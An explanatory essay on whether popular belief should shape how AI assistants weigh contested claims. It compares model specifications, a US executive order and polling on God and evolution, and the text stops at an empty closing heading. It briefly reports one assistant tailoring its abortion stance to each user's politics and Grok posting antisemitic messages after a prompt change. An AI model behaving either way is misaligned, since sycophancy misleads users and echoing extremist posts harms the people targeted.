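# Should the number of people who believe a contested claim affect how an AI assistant weights it?

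## What the number of believers could change in an assistant's answer

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many questions that have no agreed answer, including questions about politics, religion, diet and the age of the Earth. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites company figures of over 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI's and Google's systems, and many of those users ask about politics. Anyone who writes an assistant's rules or grades its answers therefore needs a policy for contested claims, meaning claims on which many people disagree. Such a policy might take into account how many people hold each view.

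*Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God* (Hunt, 2022) notes that introductions to critical thinking treat "most people believe it" as a fallacy, the *argumentum ad populum*. Yet a survey of human beliefs about the afterlife would be a bad one if it left out Islam, because about a quarter of the world's population is Muslim. Both intuitions are sound, and they are compatible because the first concerns whether a belief is true and the second concerns which beliefs an answer should cover.

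### Confidence, space and stance

Suppose a user asks only "Does God exist?" The assistant's reply will have a level of *confidence*, meaning how probable the assistant takes or presents the claim to be. It will also divide its *space*, meaning how much of the answer each view gets and how prominently it appears. Finally, it will show a *stance*, because the assistant will endorse a view, reject it or decline to take a side.

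Knowing that most people believe in a god, a designer might want an assistant to treat a god's existence as more probable, to present the case for it first and at greater length, or to endorse it. Each of these changes can be made without the others. An assistant can spend nine tenths of an answer explaining astrology, because the user wants to understand a horoscope, while treating astrology as false. It can also consider a claim very probable and still decline to endorse it, much as a doctor may keep firm political views from patients. Declining is honest as long as the assistant doesn't pretend to be unsure. If it presents a claim it considers nearly certain as a toss-up, it misinforms the user.

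Deployed systems already differ in whether they take positions. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six of them, varying only the political identity that the user mentioned in passing, and had each user press twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took positions and matched them to each user's politics. Google's Gemma took none with anyone. Anthropic's Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never with anyone else. Every system went along with the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so the reticence about abortion is a policy, not an inability. Timoneda counts a reply that discusses the question without taking a position as a refusal, which is reasonable for measuring stance. But such a reply may run to five paragraphs, and how much of that space each side gets is a separate choice.

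Schoolteachers have faced a version of this problem for much longer. *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) distinguishes between getting pupils to understand a claim, getting them to believe it, and disclosing a personal view. A teacher can promote interest in a political theory and a good grasp of it without promoting belief or disbelief. Tillson also compares "Jesus is the son of God" with "I believe that Jesus Christ is the son of God". The first puts an onus on the listener to accept the claim, while the second reports what the speaker believes and recommends the belief more weakly. The parallel with space, confidence and stance is close, though an assistant's "I think" may deserve less indulgence than a teacher's because it reaches far more people than one classroom.

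Confidence, space and stance need different rules because they serve different purposes. An assistant's confidence in a claim should track whether the claim is true, so the number of believers should affect it only as far as their belief is evidence for the claim. The space given to a view should help the reader understand the question, including who disagrees about it and why. A popular view can deserve space even if it is mistaken, because it shapes the laws, schools and families around the reader. A view that few people hold can deserve space because the user asked about it or because it has the better arguments. Stance depends on what role a single product should play when it talks privately with hundreds of millions of people who disagree with one another.

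*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from each side of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal. A side with a fifth of the population therefore counts as much as a side with four fifths, although a footnote allows for approval in proportion to size. The definition covers only disputes over values, so it applies to "do you favor carbon taxes?" but not to "is climate change occurring?" This restriction matters because, if the same test applied to facts, any group that disliked a finding could lower the confidence with which an assistant reports it.

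Tying an answer's stance, confidence and division of space to a head count does no better. Hunt cites a 2013 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, for the figure that 33 percent of Americans are creationists. An assistant that followed the poll would present human evolution as about two-thirds likely, give a third of its answer to creationism, and endorse evolution only as long as most people believed in it. Its stance would happen to be right, but its confidence would be far too low, and the space it gave creationism would lean towards what journalists call false balance, presenting views as equally supported when they are not.

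### Four possible bases of weight

If the number of believers isn't enough to determine how much weight a claim gets, an assistant needs another basis, either alongside that number or in place of it. Developers' rules sometimes combine more than one basis. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, ties the attention a view gets to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". The possible bases are easier to assess separately.

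A *head count* is the number or share of people who hold a view, counting experts and non-experts equally. *Expert consensus* is broad agreement among people with demonstrated competence on the question. The philosopher Neil Levy calls beliefs that contradict settled expert opinion "bad beliefs", such as the belief that global warming is a myth, and observes that large numbers of people report holding them. He advises non-experts to defer to experts when they cannot assess the evidence themselves. How far an assistant should follow this advice depends on how well it can assess the evidence, which varies by subject.

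*Evidential support* is how strongly the data and arguments favour a claim, regardless of who believes it. In a healthy field it goes together with expert consensus, but the two are distinct. *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"* (Sokal, 2026) illustrates the difference with two cases. Western biology departments today do not usually invite creationists to give seminars. Soviet biology departments around 1950 did not usually invite geneticists, because the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko were the party line and scientists who dissented risked losing their jobs or worse. A sociologist could describe the two exclusions in the same words, but the Western consensus came from two centuries of open debate, while the Soviet one came from fear. Sokal concludes that scholarly consensus is defeasible evidence, which further facts can overturn, and that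 it counts only where the field's methods lead fairly reliably to true conclusions. This conclusion does not depend on one's view of the dispute over sex and gender to which Sokal later applies it.

*Affectedness* is how much someone stands to gain or lose from how a question is answered or acted on. A large stake may give a person first-hand knowledge, but it may also give them a motive to believe what suits them. Unlike the other three, affectedness is not in itself a sign that someone is right, though it may support their claim to be heard.

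Three questions show how far these bases can diverge. The first is whether humans evolved from earlier species. Expert consensus and evidential support both favour yes about as strongly as they favour anything in science. Sokal lists the evolution of species, including humans, among the things that open debate has firmly established. The number of American believers also favours yes, but much less strongly. As for affectedness, some religious families feel that a great deal depends on the answer, which gives an assistant reason to write to them with care but not to assess the fossil evidence differently.

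Most people would answer yes to "Does God exist?", but the other considerations are less clear. Hunt estimates that around 80 percent of the world's population believes in God, and that between 7 and 13 percent, including agnostics, don't believe in any religious reality. The majority shrinks as the claim gets more specific. Roughly 57 percent belong to traditions that worship the God of Abraham, and 31 percent are Christian. People disagree about who the experts are. Philosophers of religion, theologians and cosmologists are all candidates, and Hunt leaves open whether expertise about ultimate reality exists at all. People who know the same arguments also weigh them differently. Affectedness is circular here, because on some doctrines a person's eternal fate depends on the answer, but one can count that stake at full value only by assuming that the doctrine is true.

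On the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?", a count of believers gives no weight to the animals, which have the most to lose but hold no view on the matter. Their lives are at stake, as are the livelihoods of farmers and slaughterhouse workers. Most people eat meat and presumably think it permissible, though eating it doesn't prove that they do. Moral philosophers have practice with the arguments, but it is disputed whether this makes their judgments more reliable. Research can establish what a pig feels or how much methane a herd emits, but such findings can't by themselves establish whether eating meat is wrong.

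### Testimony

The fact that people believe something can be a reason to believe it because it is a form of *testimony*. Philosophers use that word broadly for what people say or are known to believe, when someone takes it as a reason for belief. Almost everyone relies on testimony almost all the time. Hunt's example is the distance to the centre of the galaxy, about 28,000 light years, which hardly anyone could find out without an astronomer's word. An assistant relies on testimony even more heavily. Its underlying model learned by predicting the next fragment of text in huge collections of writing, so nearly everything it can report about fossils or scripture comes from something somebody wrote, and it could say little if it ignored testimony.

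Even so, a poll about human evolution is direct evidence only of what its respondents believe, whereas a fossil is evidence about evolution itself. Treating the poll as evidence for the claim requires a further premise. Hunt sets out the form of the argument using religion as the example: the overwhelming majority believe that God exists; if the overwhelming majority believe it, that provides some reason to believe it; so there is some reason to believe it. Better surveys can support only the first premise. The charge of *ad populum* is aimed at people who move from what most people believe to what one ought to believe without noticing that the second premise needs a defence.

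The number of people who believe a claim is sometimes evidence about whether it is true. Hunt imagines a chemistry exam in which you answer "endothermic" (the reaction absorbs heat) and a classmate answers "exothermic" (it gives heat off). When you compare answers, you should both lose a little confidence. If you then learn that everyone else in the class wrote "exothermic", your confidence should drop sharply, because one student is more likely to be unreliable than the whole class. This inference works because each student has studied some chemistry and worked the problem alone. If the class had all copied from one student, their answers together would be about as much evidence as a single answer. Hunt has a similar worry about religion, since most people passively absorb belief or unbelief as children and may never examine the arguments. Probability theory deals with how much evidence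 a given number of believers provides, given their competence and how much they copied, but the amount depends on how people came by the belief, which a raw total doesn't show.

If a user asks how many people believe in God, or what most Americans think about evolution, the count is the answer, and the assistant only has to get it right. The risk lies in questions that could be about either how many people hold a belief or whether it is true. A user who asks "Do people really still think eating meat is fine?" may want polling figures, or may want the assistant to agree that it isn't fine, and figures alone would not address the second request.

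### Two senses of "contested"

People can contest a claim whether or not the evidence is divided. Emily Robertson, a philosopher of education, distinguishes these cases in *The Case for Contention* (2016), a book with the historian Jonathan Zimmerman that the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Epistemic Criterion* summarises. For Robertson, a question is open until the best answer satisfies "the majority of informed persons", and then it is settled. Robertson builds on the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose conditions for a controversial subject included a dispute, fairly competent parties, lasting emotional investment and some matter of public concern. When experts disagree with a large part of the public, as they do over human evolution, every condition holds except the competence of both parties. Disputes solely among experts have competent parties but lack the public concern and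 emotional investment.

Robertson's test still involves counting people, but only informed ones. A stricter version, the "epistemic criterion", involves no counting. As Warnick and Smith state it, teachers should treat a matter as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Otherwise they may endorse the correct position. If disagreement alone were enough, whether the Holocaust happened would be a controversial question, because some people deny it. The philosopher Michael Hand, the criterion's best-known defender, answers its critics in an essay called *Revisited*. Those critics include Warnick and Smith, who object that the criterion's supporters overlook how many dimensions the problem has.

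The meat question supports them, since one short sentence combines fairly settled biology with an open moral dispute. The God question is difficult for a different reason. Many people regard the evidence as divided, but some convinced atheists and theists think it plainly favors one side, so people also disagree about which sense of "contested" applies. A drafter cannot sort such questions by consulting a poll, and there may be no method that would satisfy everyone.

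Ignorance partly explains why people still dispute a claim when the evidence is not divided. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, offers another explanation, using genetically modified crops, vaccination and climate change as examples: arguments about the science stand in for political and philosophical disagreements, and because only people with credentials may join a scientific debate, everyone else's concerns go unanswered. If that is right, a large number of dissenters is a poor reason for an assistant to lower its confidence, but a fairly good reason to look for the concern behind a user's question. If a user asks about human evolution because they are worried about Genesis, the assistant can state plainly that humans evolved, then spend several paragraphs on how religious readers have reconciled that with scripture, or failed to.

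## What published rules tell assistants to do

Some developers have written down how their assistants should answer contested questions, in documents generally called *model specifications*. OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft published a rulebook that September, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. These documents describe the behaviour developers aim for in training, which their models may not fully achieve. OpenAI admitted in October 2025, and again a year later, that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

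### How OpenAI sorts questions

The October 2025 version comes closest to giving the number of people who hold a view a formal role. In the section "Assume an objective point of view", OpenAI sorts questions by kind. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a matter of taste, such as a fondness for anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

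This sorting largely determines how the assistant answers, before anyone compares the competing views. Human evolution is classed as a question of fact, so the assistant follows the evidence. The ethics of eating meat is classed as a moral question, so the assistant withholds its opinion. "Does God exist?" doesn't clearly fit either category. It is a question of fact, not morals, but scientists don't rank the possible answers as they rank accounts of the Earth's shape.

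OpenAI makes an exception for "fundamental human rights violations". If asked whether slavery should be legal or genocide is justified, the model should clearly say that these are wrong. More generally, it should answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". The word "valid" means that the assistant doesn't have to be neutral just because some people disagree. But OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a perspective valid. If a perspective is invalid because almost everyone rejects it, the exception depends on how many people agree, and a company drafting the same rule in 1780 would have left slavery out of it. If it is invalid because the arguments for it are weak, it is hard to see why the model should stay silent on other moral questions where the arguments strongly favor one side. The reference to human rights suggests a more workable test, because a drafter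 can check whether governments have outlawed a practice by treaty, as they have with slavery and genocide.

### "Level of acceptance and evidential support"

For topics with several perspectives, OpenAI tells the model to describe significant views fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and to give the strongest arguments for each. The model should then allocate attention (what the previous section called space) "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". To its credit, the instruction does not cover confidence or stance.

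OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, and the choice of population can reverse an answer. Most of the world's people believe in God, while most academic philosophers do not. An assistant that went by local opinion would divide its answer differently in Jakarta and Stockholm. OpenAI's preference for views backed by reliable sources suggests that acceptance means something close to expert consensus, but its request for social norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions suggests the general public. One of the section's worked examples, about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, suggests a local public. The model should explain why communities there value the jirga and what its critics object to, and should not recommend replacing it with modern courts. Perhaps OpenAI means expert opinion to count for factual questions and public opinion for moral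 ones. That would be a sensible rule, but graders have to supply it themselves.

The word "and" is no clearer. "Proportionately" suggests arithmetic, and two simple ways of doing the arithmetic give very different results. Take creationism, which has the support of about a third of Americans, and suppose for the sake of illustration that the evidence favours evolution by 99 to 1. Averaging the two measures gives creationism (33 + 1) / 2 = 17 percent of the answer, or 85 words in 500. Multiplying them, and rescaling so that the shares add up to one, gives

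(0.33 × 0.01) / (0.33 × 0.01 + 0.67 × 0.99) ≈ 0.005,

which is two or three words. Under multiplication, a view with almost no evidence gets almost no space however popular it is. Under averaging, popularity alone can earn a view up to half the answer. OpenAI surely intended a guide to judgment and not a calculation, but a grader who leans towards averaging will mark the same answer differently from one who leans towards multiplying.

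The right response to a conflict between the two measures depends on the kind of question. If a popular factual claim has poor evidence, the separate instruction on factual questions applies instead, and the assistant should at most mention the claim. The rules are harder to apply when a claim has good evidence but most experts reject it. In the mid-1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had good evidence that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while most doctors still blamed stress and acid. "The strongest scientific support" favours Marshall and Warren if it refers to the evidence, but favours their opponents if it refers to what scientists thought.

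On moral questions the conflict disappears for a worse reason, which is that there is no agreed way to score how strongly the evidence supports a claim like "it is permissible to eat meat". Acceptance is then the only measure left, so the more popular moral view gets the most room. This gives popularity a large role by default, and nothing in OpenAI's commentary suggests that anyone chose this deliberately.

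The worked examples don't follow the rule. OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy gives 54 words to the case for and 64 to the case against, although American pollsters have generally found majorities in favour. The answer on whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder likewise gives each option a short paragraph. A model that learned from these examples would give two sides roughly equal room regardless of how many people held each view. None of the examples involves a popular view with poor evidence, which is where a grader most needs one. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, similarly objects that many of the examples OpenAI added a year later have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

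### Confidence and stance in the Spec

In a separate guideline on confidence in the April 2025 version, OpenAI asks the model to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake would have serious consequences. The guideline lists possible causes of uncertainty: gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, an unclear request, questions that nobody can answer definitively, and predictions about the future. The list does not include public disagreement. OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. An assistant that hedged on human evolution because many people reject it would be giving a hedged right answer when it could have given a confident one, which OpenAI ranks higher.

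An assistant also shouldn't give a claim more weight because the user believes it. Under the rule against sycophancy, meaning flattery or needless agreement, the factual content of an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. Timoneda's finding that GPT matched its position on abortion to each user's politics suggests that it can be hard to train a model to follow this rule.

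OpenAI's reasons for withholding a stance concern its own role. Its 2025 commentary says the assistant's goal is to assist humanity, "not to shape it", and accepts that the model may therefore stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a related reason for having models follow a chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's instructions first, then developers', then users'. It says that if models chose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument applies equally whether opinion is split 90 to 10 or evenly.

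Neutrality is only a default in OpenAI's rules. Under the February 2025 version, a developer can instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the person using the developer's product may not know about the instruction. OpenAI had added a limit by October 2025. Where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT itself, external customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that undermine their ability to form informed opinions.

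### How the wording changed

The sentence about acceptance and evidential support appears word for word in the February, April and October 2025 versions. OpenAI kept it while changing nearby rules. For example, in February OpenAI permitted white lies that make the model a better conversational partner, but by April it had forbidden them.

Between April and October 2025, OpenAI also added text about unpopular views. The model should now give proper cultural context for "less mainstream" cultural, religious or political traditions and describe their followers with respect. It may explain that a theory or practice has no factual evidence behind it, but without blanket condemnation or attempts to persuade. These additions partly offset the emphasis on acceptance, because they treat a small following as a reason to explain more. Public consultation may have contributed to them. OpenAI's *Model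 Release Notes* credit public input for several changes in September 2025, some of them to the part of the Spec that contains this section. OpenAI had also found that people disagreed with its principles most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI reorganised the whole Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the guidance under five values, and Mowshowitz judges the result philosophically and practically similar to what came before. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now mean being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. That looks like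 a real change from the 2025 versions, under which a user who insisted on an opinion could expect a joke about flipping an imaginary coin, and one who asked about affirmative action could expect to hear that the model had no opinions.

The new Spec also includes a default to follow relevant social norms, as Newsroom America notes. Social norms depend on what people in a community accept, so the number of people who accept something could also affect the assistant's behaviour in this way. But these norms mostly concern conduct, and an assistant can follow a community's manners without sharing its beliefs. A drafter who wants to borrow the sentence on acceptance and evidential support should cite it as a 2025 rule.

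### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. On contested questions, for example, the constitution mostly describes a role and leaves the weighing to Claude. It compares Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve a divided public and keep their politics to themselves at work. Claude should offer balanced information on these questions, avoid loaded terms, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked directly, Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one.

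Anthropic is more explicit than OpenAI about when this reticence applies. It is mainly for questions, such as abortion, on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is truly ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Claude should generally say so plainly, even to people who won't welcome it. The number of people who disagree therefore doesn't determine whether Claude should be reticent. Reticence might be appropriate on a question that divides a few hundred informed people, but not on human evolution, which tens of millions reject.

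This is close to Robertson's test for classroom controversies and has the same weakness, which is that somebody has to decide who is reasonable and informed. That is fairly easy on abortion, because there are plainly thoughtful people on both sides, but much harder on God's existence, because people disagree even about who the experts are. Anthropic leaves the decision to Claude, so the result depends heavily on how well Claude judges people whose views it doesn't share.

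On confidence, Anthropic's constitution moves further away from head counts than OpenAI's rules do. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence and reasoning, even where that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. It also warns against deliberately vague answers given only to avoid controversy. This policy puts evidence above expert consensus, or at least above the official version of it. That would have served an assistant well in Lysenko's Soviet Union, but it would work badly for a model that overrated its own ability to assess evidence. Levy's advice that non-experts defer to experts is meant for that situation.

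Anthropic does give weight to wide agreement in one place. It tells Claude to keep a very strong default towards conventional behaviour and towards basic values that most humans share, such as opposition to murder and torture. If Claude's moral reasoning reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those values, Claude should suspect the reasoning, however persuasive it seems. This is defensible because a long chain of argument can contain an error that nobody has noticed, and nearly everyone rejecting its conclusion is some evidence that it does. But the check covers only a few values with overwhelming support and mainly governs what Claude does, so it gives no reason to lean towards the side with 60 percent support in an ordinary political dispute.

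The constitution has no rule like OpenAI's for allocating space proportionally. It says Claude should be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold, in terms that their adherents would recognise. To do this, an assistant needs to know what adherents think, but not how many there are.

### Google and xAI

Google's public overview of its Gemini app says that if primary or authoritative sources can't settle a question, as with a request for a subjective opinion, Gemini should present a wide range of viewpoints unless the user has asked for a particular one. Because this test is based on verification, it avoids OpenAI's problem of deciding whose acceptance counts. But the overview doesn't specify how wide the range should be, so a view held by a dozen people could in principle be included.

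xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published system prompts for its chatbot Grok, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. In July 2025 these told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Evidential support was the stated basis, along with a standing discount on one group's opinions. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages on the social network X, and xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness. The company's explanation was that a separate change had made Grok prone to echo what X users had already posted, including extremist posts. If so, the assistant was supposed to resist received opinion and ended up absorbing the opinion of whoever happened to be in the thread.

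### The US federal requirements

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. It doesn't directly regulate what a company offers to the public, though a company may prefer not to maintain two versions.

The order sets two requirements. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Popular disagreement with reliable information doesn't count as a reason for uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user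 prompts for them, for example by asking for a one-sided argument, or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, followed with guidance directing agencies to write both principles into their contracts. Agencies must also obtain documentation from vendors, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and a way for users to report outputs that break the rules. These requirements cover disclosure and procedure, but do not specify how much of an answer should go to the majority view and how much to a minority view.

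The hard part of the order is separating ideology from accuracy. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma, and many Americans would call that choice a political judgment. Some of its cases are easier, such as its complaint that a model said nobody should misgender another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI had included almost the same dilemma in its February 2025 Spec, where the only acceptable answer is that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be okay. Few people of any politics would reject that answer, so the example doesn't help with questions on which large numbers of people disagree.

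### Whether an assistant can be neutral at all

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible – But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues, 2025) argues that no rule of this kind can make an assistant fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and because bias enters through the training data, the algorithms and the way users interact with a system. The paper adds that neutrality isn't always desirable.

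In its Model Spec, OpenAI says it wants the model to represent significant viewpoints "without imposing an editorial stance", but every way of handling a contested topic involves an editorial choice. Dividing space in proportion to acceptance favours the majority, and dividing it equally favours the minority. Leaving the topic out favours the status quo, as OpenAI acknowledges when it calls refusing to discuss a polarising subject "a form of agenda".

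Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight techniques developers can use to approximate it. Some apply to a single answer, such as declining to respond, presenting several reasonable views, or telling the user that the answer may be slanted. Others apply to the design of a whole system. The last concerns the market. If people can choose among many assistants with different leanings, the range may be more balanced than any one of them.

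This seems right but incomplete. An answer that leaves out a side's best argument is more slanted than one that includes it, even if neither is perfectly neutral. Still, presenting "reasonable views" requires deciding which views are reasonable, and a drafter who wants to avoid that decision may be tempted to rely on a poll. Greater accuracy doesn't remove the problem either. Stray (2025) points out in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* that an assistant can deceive people using only true facts, and that one trained to have no effect on anyone's beliefs would have to lie to people who were about to change their minds. Stray instead proposes the equal-approval test from the previous section, which measures how well an answer treats the people on each side rather than how many there are.

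The table shows the basis that each document uses. Only the 2025 Spec ties space to how widely people accept a view.

| Document | Confidence | Space | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, 2025 versions | Evidential support and the model's own uncertainty | Acceptance, by an unspecified population, together with evidential support | Evidential support on facts; none by default on moral questions, except human rights violations |
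| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026, as Constantin and Newsroom America describe it | What the model knows and is uncertain about | No basis reported | An objective approach by default; may take a side when asked |
| Anthropic's constitution, January 2026 | Evidential support, even against official bodies | Balance on contested questions, with no proportional rule | Reticence where reasonable, informed people disagree; plain answers where evidence is clear |
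| Google's overview of the Gemini app | Primary and authoritative sources | A wide range of views where such sources can't settle the question | No single view on subjective topics unless the user asks for one |
| xAI's Grok prompt, July 2025 | Evidential support, with media opinion discounted | No proportional rule | Willing to make unpopular claims if well substantiated |
| US executive order, July 2025 | Reliable information, with gaps and contradictions acknowledged | No rule | Nonpartisan unless the user prompts for a judgment or can readily see it |

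## Establishing how many people hold a view

OpenAI's 2025 rule tied the space a view gets to its level of acceptance. Anyone who applies such a rule needs a figure for that level, which requires choosing a population, stating the exact claim and deciding who counts as holding it. Each choice can move the result by tens of percentage points. The share of people who believe in God depends on whether the population is the world or Sweden, whether "God" means any god or the God of Abraham, and whether someone baptised as a baby who never thinks about the matter counts as a believer.

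The right population to survey depends on what the figure is for. A user in Jakarta who wants to know what people around them think needs an Indonesian survey, while a user who asks what humanity believes needs a global one. If someone wants to use the figure as evidence that the claim is true, which raises its own problems, national borders have no obvious relevance.

### Members and believers

The standard counts of the world's religions come from the Pew Research Center. *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and registers covering 201 countries and territories. By its estimates, Christians made up 28.8 percent of the world's population in 2020 (2.3 billion people), Muslims 25.6 percent, people with no religious affiliation 24.2 percent (1.9 billion), Hindus 14.9 percent (1.2 billion),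 Buddhists 4.1 percent (324 million), Jews about 0.2 percent (14.8 million), and followers of all other religions 2.2 percent.

These figures describe which religious group people identify with, which may differ from what they believe. Many of the censuses and surveys include a question like "What is your religion, if any?" The totals also count children, including those too young to have an opinion on whether God exists. A third of the world's Muslims are under 15. Pew therefore counts members, but a rule about the acceptance of a claim needs a count of *adherents*, the people who actually hold the view.

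Some members of a religion don't hold its beliefs, and some people who hold them aren't members. Pew estimates that 24.2 percent of the world's population has no religious affiliation, about twice the highest estimate of unbelievers in *Common Consent Arguments for Belief in God*, 13 percent. Both figures could be right, because many people who claim no religion still believe in a god or make offerings to their ancestors. China affects the global count most, with 1.3 billion of the world's 1.9 billion unaffiliated people. Pew used to adjust Chinese survey results with its own estimates, because the surveys often miss people's religious identity. It now counts only those who report a *zongjiao*, or formal religion, since that is closest to what it measures elsewhere. On this measure, 10 percent of China's population has a religion. The new method raised Pew's estimate of the unaffiliated share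 of the world's population, even though beliefs in China had not changed.

Surveys can miscount believers, since in many countries unbelievers have good reason to hide their unbelief. Hunt also doubts whether everyone who professes a belief holds it, because a person who believed there was a lion behind them would run, yet people who say that liars will burn in a lake of fire go on lying. That test seems too strict by everyday standards of belief, since smokers know that smoking kills and smoke anyway, but it does suggest that some professed beliefs are weaker than a "yes" on a form implies.

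A church's official teaching is a poor guide to how many of its members hold a view. The Washington Times (2024) gives God-guided evolution as the position of the Catholic Church. In a 2018 Pew survey, 56 percent of American Catholics chose that answer, according to Christianity Today's *A Poll on Theistic Evolution*. Another 30 percent said that humans evolved and God had no role, and 13 percent said that humans have always existed in their present form. The Church permits belief in evolution without requiring it, so the 13 percent don't contradict its teaching, but the 30 percent do, because the Church teaches that God guides creation. An assistant that assumed every Catholic held the Church's position would be wrong about more than four in ten American Catholics.

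### The wording of the question

An experiment in the 2018 survey shows why relying on a single poll is risky. Pew Research Center (2019) randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. Half were first asked whether humans have evolved over time or have existed in their present form since the beginning of time, and only those who chose evolution were then asked whether God played a part. The other half got a single question with three options: evolution without God, evolution that God guided or allowed, and no evolution. In the two-question format, 31 percent of Americans denied human evolution, compared with 18 percent in the single-question format. Christianity Today's *Origins Opinion Surveys Evolve from 'How' to 'Who'* (2019) reports a sample of more than 2,500 people. With random assignment in a sample that size, the format almost certainly caused the difference.

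The effect was largest among the groups for whom the question is most sensitive. Funk (2019) reports in *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they're asked* that 66 percent of white evangelical Protestants took the creationist position when asked two questions, but 62 percent said humans had evolved when asked one. Among Black Protestants, the creationist share fell from 59 percent with two questions to 27 percent with one.

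Pew suspects that some religious people who accept evolution pick the creationist answer because it is the only way to register their faith. But in 2006, Pew let half its respondents say whether they believed in God before asking about evolution, and 50 percent of them accepted evolution, compared with 51 percent of the rest. Apparently a chance to mention God wasn't enough, and respondents wanted an answer that combined God with evolution. Answers also depend on whether the question mentions humans or animals. In 2013, 27 percent of white evangelicals said that "humans and other living things" had evolved, but 41 percent said so of "animals and other living things". Among white mainline Protestants, the share fell from 78 percent for humans to 66 percent for animals, for no obvious reason.

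Pew has since adopted the single question. In its 2023–24 survey of 36,908 adults, 17 percent said humans have always existed in their present form, 47 percent chose evolution with God's guidance or permission, and 33 percent chose evolution without God (Branch, *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*).

Gallup's *Majority Still Credits God for Humankind, but Not Creationism* gives its latest results, from May 2024: 37 percent of Americans said God created humans in their present form within about the past 10,000 years, 34 percent said humans evolved with God's guidance, and 24 percent said they evolved without it. The 37 percent is the lowest since Gallup first asked in 1982, but it is more than double Pew's figure. The number of options can't explain this difference, because Gallup also offers three in a single question. Gallup's creationist option is also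 more specific than Pew's because it includes a date, and a more specific claim should have fewer believers. The most likely explanation is that Gallup's option names God as the creator and Pew's doesn't mention God, so some people choose Gallup's because it sounds devout and pay little attention to the date.

Other polls suggest that many of these opinions are loosely held. In July 2026, Research Co. (2026) let Americans say how sure they were. It found that 29 percent thought God "definitely" created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years, 10 percent thought God "probably" did, and 14 percent weren't sure about human origins. In 2007 Gallup asked about evolution and creationism separately, and 53 percent called evolution definitely or probably true, while 66 percent said the same of creationism (*Evolution, Creationism, Intelligent Design*). Those figures add up to 119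 percent, so at least 19 percent of Americans endorsed both.

The choice of poll can therefore determine how much space an answer gives a view. Under the averaging rule that gave creationism 85 words in 500, Pew's 17 percent would give it 45 words and Gallup's 37 percent would give it 95. Pew's single question is probably the better measure of how many Americans reject human evolution, because it doesn't make people choose between evolution and God. The assistant should still tell a user who asks that the figure runs from about a sixth to nearly two fifths, depending on the wording.

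### Guesses about the majority

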